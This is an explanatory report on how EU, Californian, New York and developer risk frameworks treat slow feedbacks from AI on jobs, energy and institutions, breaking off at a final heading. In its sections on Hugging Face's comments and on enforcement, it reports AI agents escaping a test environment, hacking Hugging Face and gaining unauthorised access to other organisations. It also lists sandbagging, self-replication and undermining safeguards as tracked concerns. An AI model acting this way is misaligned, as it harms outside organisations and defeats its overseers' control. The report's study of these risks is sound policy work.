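# How frontier AI risk assessments treat feedbacks with labour markets, energy use and institutions

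## What a frontier AI risk assessment is, and what counts as a feedback

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and do office work that its makers never listed as a use. Before releasing such a model, a company usually carries out a risk assessment, a structured process for identifying possible harms, analysing how they could arise, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging whether they are acceptable. The company uses the result to help decide whether to deploy, restrict or withhold the model.

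Many of these harms are easy to picture as events, such as a criminal using the model to break into a hospital's network or an AI agent wiping a company's records. Mass use of AI also has slower effects on which jobs employers fill, how much electricity data centres use, and how much work courts, schools and tax offices have to do. Some of these effects in turn change how companies build AI, how people use it or how governments control it. Anyone assessing a model therefore has to decide how far beyond the model to follow its consequences.

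### Who carries out the assessments

Developers are the first to assess a model and have the most access to it, and they can test it with its safeguards switched off. Many publish a framework in advance that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a legal term for large-scale risks specific to what those models can do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The office prefers to try technical talks first and use these powers only if talks fail, according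 to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, as the Commission explained in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

In the United States, government testing of AI models formally depends on developers' agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates models before and after release under arrangements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That summer, the White House finalised a separate framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies take part voluntarily, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI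 models' hacking powers*, but the arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system in mid-October, when the government had still not published the framework.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but it has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on getting access to them. In September 2026 the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

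Unlike developers, international panels review the evidence on AI as a whole and make no release decisions. The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts, and the United Nations' *AI explained* describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). This division of duties matters a good deal for slow social effects, because a developer that can hold back a model sees mainly its own product, and a panel that can look at all models together has no power to hold any back.

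### The usual steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It takes this sequence from ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. In that standard, monitoring and reporting run alongside all the other stages. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, follows much the same order. The hospital attack can illustrate what happens at each stage.

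In the planning stage, assessors decide which model and which uses to assess, whose harm to consider, and how much risk is too much. This stage gets little attention, but if assessors leave employment out of scope here, no later test will cover it.

In the identification step, assessors list the ways the model could cause harm and write a scenario for each. In one scenario, a person with modest technical skill uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and shuts down several wards.

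In the analysis stage, assessors collect evidence. Some comes from model evaluations, which test the model itself, for example on whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a practice network. Other evidence comes from outside the model, through past incidents, interviews with experts or forecasts of general trends. Risk modelling then connects the test results to harm. For example, a model that can break into a practice network does damage only if somebody tries it on a real network and the defences there fail.

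**Estimation.** The assessors put a probability and a severity on the harm. Under the Code they may use words such as "moderate", a matrix, or figures. With figures, the simplest summary is a product:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose they put the chance of such an attack in the coming year at 2% and the damage at €50 million. The expected loss is then €1 million. (These numbers are invented.)

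**Acceptance.** The company compares the estimate with criteria it set beforehand. Signatories of the Code define risk tiers, the Code's name for capability thresholds, and add a safety margin in case, for example, the model improves after the tests. If the risk is too high, the company has to restrict the model, withhold it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

After release, the company monitors the model through user feedback, incident reports and independent test results. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at set points throughout its life.

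The estimate in the hospital case assumes the surroundings stay the same. But if hospitals respond to the model's release by employing fewer network engineers, since the model now does their routine work, the release will have made the 2% too low. Testing the model in isolation would not have revealed this error.

### One-way effects and feedback loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which an effect of AI deployment goes on to change the development, use or governance of AI. Effects that don't do this are one-way, but they can still do serious harm. For example, when a publisher starts translating its manuals with AI, its freelance translators lose income. That effect is one-way if the lost income doesn't lead to any change in how AI is developed, used or governed.

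A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that started it. For example, if accounting firms give their junior work to AI, they hire fewer trainees, so ten years later fewer people have learned to check a set of accounts. Firms that are short of checkers then rely on AI even more.

A balancing loop dampens the original change. For example, companies build data centres to run AI, the data centres raise the price of electricity, and the higher price makes further data centres less attractive to build.

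A link in a feedback loop is positive if the two quantities it connects move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number.

- Accounting: reliance on AI → (−) trainees hired → (+) experienced checkers → (−) reliance on AI. Two minuses, so the loop reinforces.
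- Electricity: data centres → (+) power demand → (+) power price → (−) new data centres. One minus, so the loop balances.

Diagrams that join many variables in this way are called systems maps.

The labels describe a loop's direction and don't imply that it is good or bad. The balancing loop slows the building of data centres partly by raising the price of power, which households also pay. Drawing a loop doesn't show that it operates. If accounting firms find another way to train people, the second link in the first chain no longer holds. Speed matters too, because a shortage of experienced auditors takes a decade to appear, and by then the firms will have replaced the AI system that started it many times. Each link needs its own evidence, and so does the strength of the loop as a whole.

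### Misuse, accident and structure

Most discussion of AI risk used to sort harms into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, the culprit or the faulty system, when the chain is often much longer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they act.

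Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railway before the First World War. On one prominent account, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran properly and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the point about technology holds even if this example is weak. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Their test for a structural cause is whether the risk would stay about the same if one person behaved differently.

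Structure also influences AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. When AI changes incentives and those incentives in turn change AI, the result is a feedback loop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not trace a complete loop in any single case, but they name labour displacement as one structural effect, in which AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital.

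Lost jobs are also a good example of diffuse harm, which builds up from many uses of many systems and has no single triggering incident. Entry-level jobs could slowly disappear across an industry even though every employer acted lawfully and every model did what its buyer wanted. The loss would then be neither misuse, which requires a wrongdoer, nor an accident, which requires a malfunction. Removing any one employer or model would barely change the outcome. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. The review records how scholars describe these risks but does not judge whether the descriptions are plausible.

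Diffuse harm is hard to assess one model at a time. A developer may honestly estimate that its own model contributes little to the loss of entry-level jobs. Every other developer may do the same, and no one is responsible for adding up the estimates. Developers can fairly reply that a software company is badly placed to forecast a national labour market, and that withholding one model would achieve little if competitors released theirs. This is a reason to give the work to someone else, but it doesn't affect how large the harm is.

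The division into accident, misuse and structural risk is not sharp. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a perspective on any risk, so they think it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, they note, was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into categories, including one for harmful feedback loops, but concedes that it is hard to tell which cause came first. Clarke and Whittlestone's looser reading works better for tracing feedbacks, because a single loop can involve accidents, misuse and structure. For example, the hospital cut its network engineers for structural reasons, and misuse followed.

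### A scale for how far an assessment goes

A document may only mention jobs, or it may work out how job losses would affect the oversight of AI. This report uses its own four-step scale, shown below, to distinguish these cases. The scale has no official standing, and the example statements and the figures in them are invented.

| Step | What the assessment does | Invented statement about jobs |
|---|---|---|
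| Named | Lists the effect | "AI could displace junior accountants." |
| Measured | Reports data on the effect | "Advertisements for junior accountants fell by 12% in the two years after firms adopted AI tools." |
| Projected | Traces the effect forward from AI capability | "If the next model can finish a day-long audit task unaided, firms will cut a further 20% of junior posts within three years." |
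| Fed back | Models the return effect on AI or its governance | "Those cuts will leave too few experienced auditors to check AI-written accounts by 2036. Firms will rely more on automated checks, so we have raised our estimate of undetected errors." |

A forecast that only extends the past trend in job advertisements does not count as projected, because it would be the same whatever the next model could do. A passing remark that job losses "may weaken oversight" counts only as naming a return effect. An assessment reaches the last step only if it describes, in words or numbers, how the effect feeds back and what it changes.

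A document on a higher step is not necessarily more accurate. A careful count of job advertisements can be more useful to a labour ministry than an elaborate feedback loop in which every link is a guess.

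## Which risks the law requires developers to assess

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of frontier models to assess certain risks. None of the three laws mentions lost entry-level jobs or overloaded public offices. The EU's rules allow a developer to include such effects, but also to drop them at several points. The two American laws define catastrophe so narrowly that slow, spread-out harm almost never qualifies.

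### The European definition of systemic risk

The duty to assess systemic risks comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Article 3(65) defines the term, and an appendix to the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, breaks the definition into three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
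- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

In everyday use, a systemic risk is one that spreads through the connected parts of a system. The legal definition keeps part of this meaning, but when it excludes a risk, the reason is usually that the risk isn't linked to frontier capabilities.

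The Act gives developers little guidance on how to carry out the assessment. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission filled this gap with the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out the procedure in a chapter on safety and security. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have a strong incentive to sign the Code because regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. However, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's obligations in some other way.

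### Four mandatory risks and an open list

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a risk can enter the assessment in two ways. Appendix 1.4 specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model helps someone cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
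- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer compiles its own list of other risks. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types of risk to start from: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, public mental health, privacy and non-human welfare. Employment is not among them, though economic security comes close. A developer must use the examples when compiling its list, but the appendix does not require it to include any particular one.

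The developer must also consider outside information, such as past incidents, general research and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated. This gives the panel some influence over what goes on the lists. If the panel published a finding about junior hiring, every signatory would have to consider it. In one of the Code's recitals, signatories are also told to extrapolate current adoption rates when they look for risks.

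The developer then checks each candidate against the three parts of the legal definition. Appendix 1.2 calls these parts "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics". The table applies them to an AI-enabled attack on hospitals and to the loss of entry-level jobs. Its answers are plausible judgements and do not come from the Code.

| Contributing characteristic | Attack on hospitals | Loss of entry-level jobs |
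|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Grows with the model's reach | Partly, since one attacker may be enough | Yes |
| Can happen fast | Yes | Usually not |
| Compounds or cascades | Yes, if other hospitals have to take the patients | Yes, if fewer trainees now mean fewer experts later |
| Is hard to reverse | Deaths are, damaged computers less so | Partly, since training a new cohort takes years |
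| A few actors or events do outsized harm | Yes | No, thousands of employers each contribute a little |

The last row counts against diffuse harm almost by definition. Of the six characteristics, "compounding or cascading" is the closest to a feedback loop. It covers risks that can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, whether or not the chain leads back to AI. But because it is only a contributing characteristic, it can strengthen the case for a risk that meets the legal definition but cannot make up for a failure to meet it. A developer could accept that job losses set off a reinforcing loop and still leave them out by arguing that they are not specific to frontier capabilities.

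### Following entry-level jobs through the Code

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can finish a day-long audit task unaided, and the developer's economists expect accounting firms to hire fewer trainees.

The developer may never list the risk. Staff could read "economic security" as covering only bank runs and supply shocks, and it would be hard to call the resulting list a breach of the Code. Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, gives them little reason to look further. The capabilities it mentions include automating AI research but not other kinds of work. However, the appendix is explicitly non-exhaustive, and it mentions the number of business users and the vulnerability of the social environment, so a conscientious team would find reasons to keep considering the risk.

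If job losses do make the list, they will most likely be excluded because the harm must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Older and cheaper models can already match invoices and draft routine letters, so the developer can argue that trainees would lose those tasks anyway. A good reply is that only the newest model can take over the whole day's audit, which may be what makes a trainee dispensable. But this reply may not hold for long, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new model, and rivals catch up in the meantime. By the time the jobs are lost, the abilities behind the losses may be common, and the harm will no longer look specific to frontier models.

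The rest of the definition is easier to meet. Accounting firms across the EU could get the model through software they already use, which would spread the effect along the value chain. A marked fall in junior hiring across a profession is plausibly a significant impact on the EU market, although Appendix 1.2 gives no figure for "significant".

Measure 2.2 then requires the developer to write an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail. One scenario might end with a fall in the number of trainee auditors. A longer one might continue to 2036, when too few experienced auditors remain to check AI-written accounts. Either could satisfy the wording, but only the longer one includes a feedback.

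The Code's suggested methods for gathering evidence suit this case fairly well, because they include market analyses, expert panels and surveys of people the model affects. Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model the risk using at least state-of-the-art methods. The Code's glossary describes such modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. A pathway may feed back into the development or governance of AI, but the measure doesn't require anyone to check whether it does.

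Measure 3.4 calls for an estimate of probability and severity, which fits a gradual decline badly. Some fall in junior hiring may be close to certain, so the developer would need to work out how much of it comes from this particular model:

model's contribution = harm with the model − harm without it

Suppose ten similar models together lead firms to cut 50,000 junior posts. If any one of them disappeared, its customers would switch to the other nine, and firms would still cut 49,000. Each developer can truthfully report a contribution of 1,000. The ten reports add up to 10,000, and the remaining 40,000 cuts appear in none of them. (The figures are invented.)

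A developer can still judge a risk acceptable at this stage. For the four mandatory risks, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable tiers based on model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It has to justify those criteria and add a safety margin, but, as CSET pointed out, it chooses the level of risk it will accept. The audit model's developer could decide that a fall in junior hiring is acceptable as long as total employment in accounting remains stable. It could then release the model even if the profession had almost stopped training people.

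If the developer found the risk unacceptable, most of the Code's examples of safety measures would be unsuitable. Training the model to refuse audit work would remove what customers are paying for, whereas training it to refuse questions about nerve agents leaves nearly all of them unaffected. The most useful example is gradually widening access, which would give firms and training colleges some time to adapt.

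The developer has to explain to the AI Office how it looked for risks of the five broad types, so officials could ask why its assessment left out jobs. The public would often be unable to ask, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions, which CSET criticised.

On the four-step scale, the Code names economic security and the environment. Developers must model and estimate any harm that meets the legal definition, which comes close to "projected". Measures 2.1 to 4.1 don't require them to reach the "fed back" step.

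### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, and its key definitions follow California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

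Under both definitions, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must also meet all of these conditions:

- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and loss exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

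The loss of entry-level jobs meets almost none of the legal criteria. If 40,000 junior accountants each lost $30,000 in pay, the total would be $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold. But lost pay is not obviously a loss of property, no single incident caused it, and a model that prepares accounts as instructed does none of the listed things. New York's text also excludes falls in share value, so a drop in the accounting firms' market value would not count toward the threshold.

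Even without the single-incident requirement, the laws would not cover AI's effects on energy and employment. Suppose demand from data centres overloads a regional grid and the blackout does $2 billion of damage to property. This is a single incident with enough damage to qualify, but neither law covers it because drawing electricity is not one of the listed behaviours.

An earlier draft of SB 53 was wider in some respects. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people but covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A California State Assembly bill analysis shows that it also counted damage to "rights in money or property". A months-long fraud made up of thousands of small thefts would easily have fitted this wording. Under the enacted text, a lawyer would have to argue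 that the whole campaign was one incident. Even the draft probably would not have covered ordinary office automation, because it required a dangerous capability.

These definitions determine what large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to publish. These developers must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results of their assessments whenever they deploy a new frontier model. They are free to assess other harms too, but they can comply fully without mentioning employment, electricity or public institutions.

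California and New York will review their laws differently. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Its review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office will report annually from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the state's law, so it could propose a wider definition of harm.

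### Whether developers should assess diffuse harm

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter want a narrow duty. In a statement accompanying the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, they said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Their argument is about what the Act means and how many companies it should cover, and they did not claim that other harms are unimportant.

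There are also practical arguments for a narrow duty. Effects are hard to attribute to one developer because withholding a single product may change very little, as in the case of the ten audit models. Some effects are also hard to measure before release: a developer can test whether a model breaks into a practice network, but no laboratory test will reveal how many trainees accounting firms will hire in three years. Labour ministries, statistical offices and energy regulators already have this job, along with the data and legal mandate to do it, and the Code's recitals describe the Code as one part of a wider body of EU law.

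The difficulty of measuring these feedbacks is not a strong reason to leave them out, because the Code requires developers to assess loss of control, whose probability is also very hard to estimate. Official statistics show how many trainees firms hired, but not which tasks those firms gave to which model. The developer may know that from its usage data. It is hard to attribute effects to any one developer, but somebody still has to estimate the total effect.

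Hugging Face argued for a broader scope in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the Code's first draft. It runs a platform for sharing AI models, many of them from small developers. It objected that the draft neglected likely harms in favour of remote ones. It thought the main danger was companies using immature AI at enormous scale with no bad intent. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a global computer outage, and systems that summarise people's histories to decide on unemployment benefits. It suspected that the draft focused on risks that large developers had already chosen for their own frameworks, which would make agreement easier but leave outsiders struggling to get their concerns heard.

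The final Code kept four of the draft's six categories as mandatory risks. Of the other two, large-scale discrimination became one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, and automated AI research moved to the list of risk sources, which fits Hugging Face's complaint that it was at most a risk factor. Hugging Face also wanted a broader shift towards harms from ordinary commercial use, which did not happen.

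Hugging Face's December 2024 description of loss of control as "speculative" is now harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Hugging Face's point about ordinary commercial use still holds, since it doesn't depend on that judgement. That point supports a duty to assess unreliable software and unfair benefit decisions more directly than a duty to assess job losses or electricity demand, neither of which Hugging Face discussed.

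Hugging Face also proposed that developers supply timely and reliable information about their models and that independent researchers use it to study the risks, with a body such as the AI Office's scientific panel coordinating the work. For diffuse harm, this division of labour looks better than either extreme. In the audit example, each company would report how much junior accounting work its model does, and the panel would estimate the combined effect of all ten. The Code already requires developers to tell the AI Office about a model's past and expected uses and to take the panel's findings into account. But it doesn't require them to break usage down by occupation, and without that breakdown the panel would have little data to combine.

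### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 recipients got requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

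The public side of this work has mostly concerned break-ins by AI agents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Monitoring use could also produce evidence about jobs, but so far the Commission has publicly linked it to hacking.

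Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Legal experts are less sure how far its powers reach (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It is unclear, for example, whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). If lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, a case about trainee accountants would be far more uncertain. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

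Officials have depended heavily on companies to announce their own incidents. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Companies make no such announcements when hiring falls gradually, so someone has to look for the decline. The AI Office has opened a complaints tool that any person or organisation can use to report a suspected breach. A trade union could complain that a developer had ignored the loss of entry-level jobs, but it would first have to show that this loss meets the legal definition of a systemic risk.

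## What developers' frameworks and risk reports examine

AI companies wrote frameworks for managing catastrophic risk before any law required them to. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York then built on those frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The narrow scope of the laws is therefore probably due in part to what the companies had already chosen to examine.

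OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allow the companies to study effects on jobs, electricity or public institutions, but an effect can trigger safeguards or delay a release only if the framework covers it. OpenAI's rules make it very hard to add slow social effects, while Anthropic's are less restrictive. Both companies closely track one effect on work: AI taking over their own researchers' jobs.

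### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests each frontier model before release for dangerous abilities in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

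To become a Tracked Category, a risk must meet all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
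- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could repair it.

These criteria date from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 update. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, citing its agent's attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability. It did not mention the five criteria.

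The table applies the criteria to three slow effects of AI. OpenAI has not published such a test, so its answers are only one reasonable reading.

| Criterion | Mass job loss | Strain on the power grid | Decline of public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly. Tests show which tasks a model can do, but not whom firms will hire | No. Demand depends on the amount of use and on the hardware | Barely. Budgets and staffing matter as much as AI |
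| Severe | Possibly | Only in a very large blackout | Possibly, but hard to price |
| Net new | Partly. Recessions destroy jobs too, but they don't supply a cheap substitute for office workers | Mostly not. Other industries can overload a grid | Partly. Budget cuts can do it, but floods of AI-written claims are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually neither | A blackout is instantaneous, rising prices are not | Slow, and hard but not impossible to reverse |

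None of the three meets every criterion. Job loss could be severe enough, since four million people each losing $50,000 in pay would lose $200 billion in total. OpenAI's wording is broader here than California's, which covers only property damage. However, employers would save the pay that workers lose, so OpenAI could argue that the net damage to the economy is much smaller.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes most slow effects. Job loss looks repairable because governments can retrain people and pay them benefits. But a government that relies on income tax has less money for this when fewer people earn wages. The harm may look irremediable only to an assessor who traces both effects together, because someone assessing only jobs will assume that public budgets can fund the remedy, and someone assessing only budgets will assume that employment will recover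 and restore tax revenue.

OpenAI also has a less demanding list, called Research Categories, for abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". It has five entries:

- acting autonomously over long periods
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- self-replication
- undermining safeguards
- help with nuclear or radiological weapons

The ability to do a full day's office work unaided could arguably qualify. OpenAI would then have to work out how that ability might lead to severe harm, develop ways to measure it, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI could therefore add job loss to the framework without changing the framework's rules, but it has not done so far.

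### How other developers choose their risks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has no numerical harm threshold. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as those with the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

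Nor does the policy contain a checklist like OpenAI's. Anthropic must instead publish regular Risk Reports and explain in each one how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. The reports have to cover at least four:

- People with basic technical training use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- Well-funded teams use AI in place of the rare experts they would need to develop new ones.
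- AI systems with unintended goals carry out sabotage in important settings, such as AI companies or governments.
- AI automates research in fields where sudden progress could upset the global balance of power.

A collapse in employment that destabilised many countries could fit Anthropic's definition, even if no single incident triggered it. The policy therefore covers diffuse harm more readily than OpenAI's criteria do. The drawback is that outsiders would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken its own rule by leaving jobs out of its assessments.

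Legal duties don't set the limits of these two frameworks. Anthropic deals with California's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May for the Californian and European rules.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a phrase the EU also uses in its legal definition of systemic risk. The framework is built around capability thresholds, which DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. Like Anthropic, Google treats its framework as one part of a larger set of safety practices. The new version merged two risk domains, misalignment and the automation of machine-learning research, according to an analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis called the update an improvement overall but criticised its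 thin governance section and reliance on internal judgement.

Capability thresholds don't suit harms that depend on how much a model is used. A model might strain a regional grid with a hundred million users and have no noticeable effect with a thousand. Its capabilities, and so its position relative to the threshold, would be the same in both cases.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, developed its framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. To assess a risk, the laboratory considers the environment in which people deploy a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this method to seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, and uncontrolled AI research. An update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) concentrates on five.

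Social effects fit naturally into an assessment of the deployment environment. For example, a tax office that has lost half its auditors is an easier target for AI-assisted fraud. An assessor could use the method to examine this vulnerability without treating the loss of auditors as a catastrophe in itself.

### The automation of AI researchers

OpenAI defines its High threshold for self-improvement by comparison with human labour. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable, mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At the Critical level, AI research would be fully automated. One sign would be OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

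Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale:

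one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly increase would be 81-fold, not 18-fold.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a reinforcing loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. OpenAI warns that new risks could then appear faster than its existing oversight could find and reduce them. Anthropic says AI might by then do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and a model could manipulate the evidence, so it would require a much higher standard of proof. This counts as "fed back" on the four-step scale because both companies explain how the effect returns and what it changes.

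Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This extra review is useful as long as people still do their own checking. If it led Anthropic to employ fewer human reviewers, the company would face the same problem as the accounting firms that stop training auditors.

The frameworks count the replacement of researchers because it speeds up AI development, not because the researchers might lose their jobs. Replacing accountants affects AI development more slowly and through more steps, so it makes sense to put researchers first. But this difference in speed and evidence doesn't show that other occupations are irrelevant to AI risk.

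The example also weakens the argument that effects on work are too hard to measure, because neither company dropped AI self-improvement as a risk when it proved hard to measure. OpenAI describes it as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with consequences that could be hard to predict. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out its threshold for AI research required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the company's report.

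Even hacking, which is easier to test, has proved hard to assess. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

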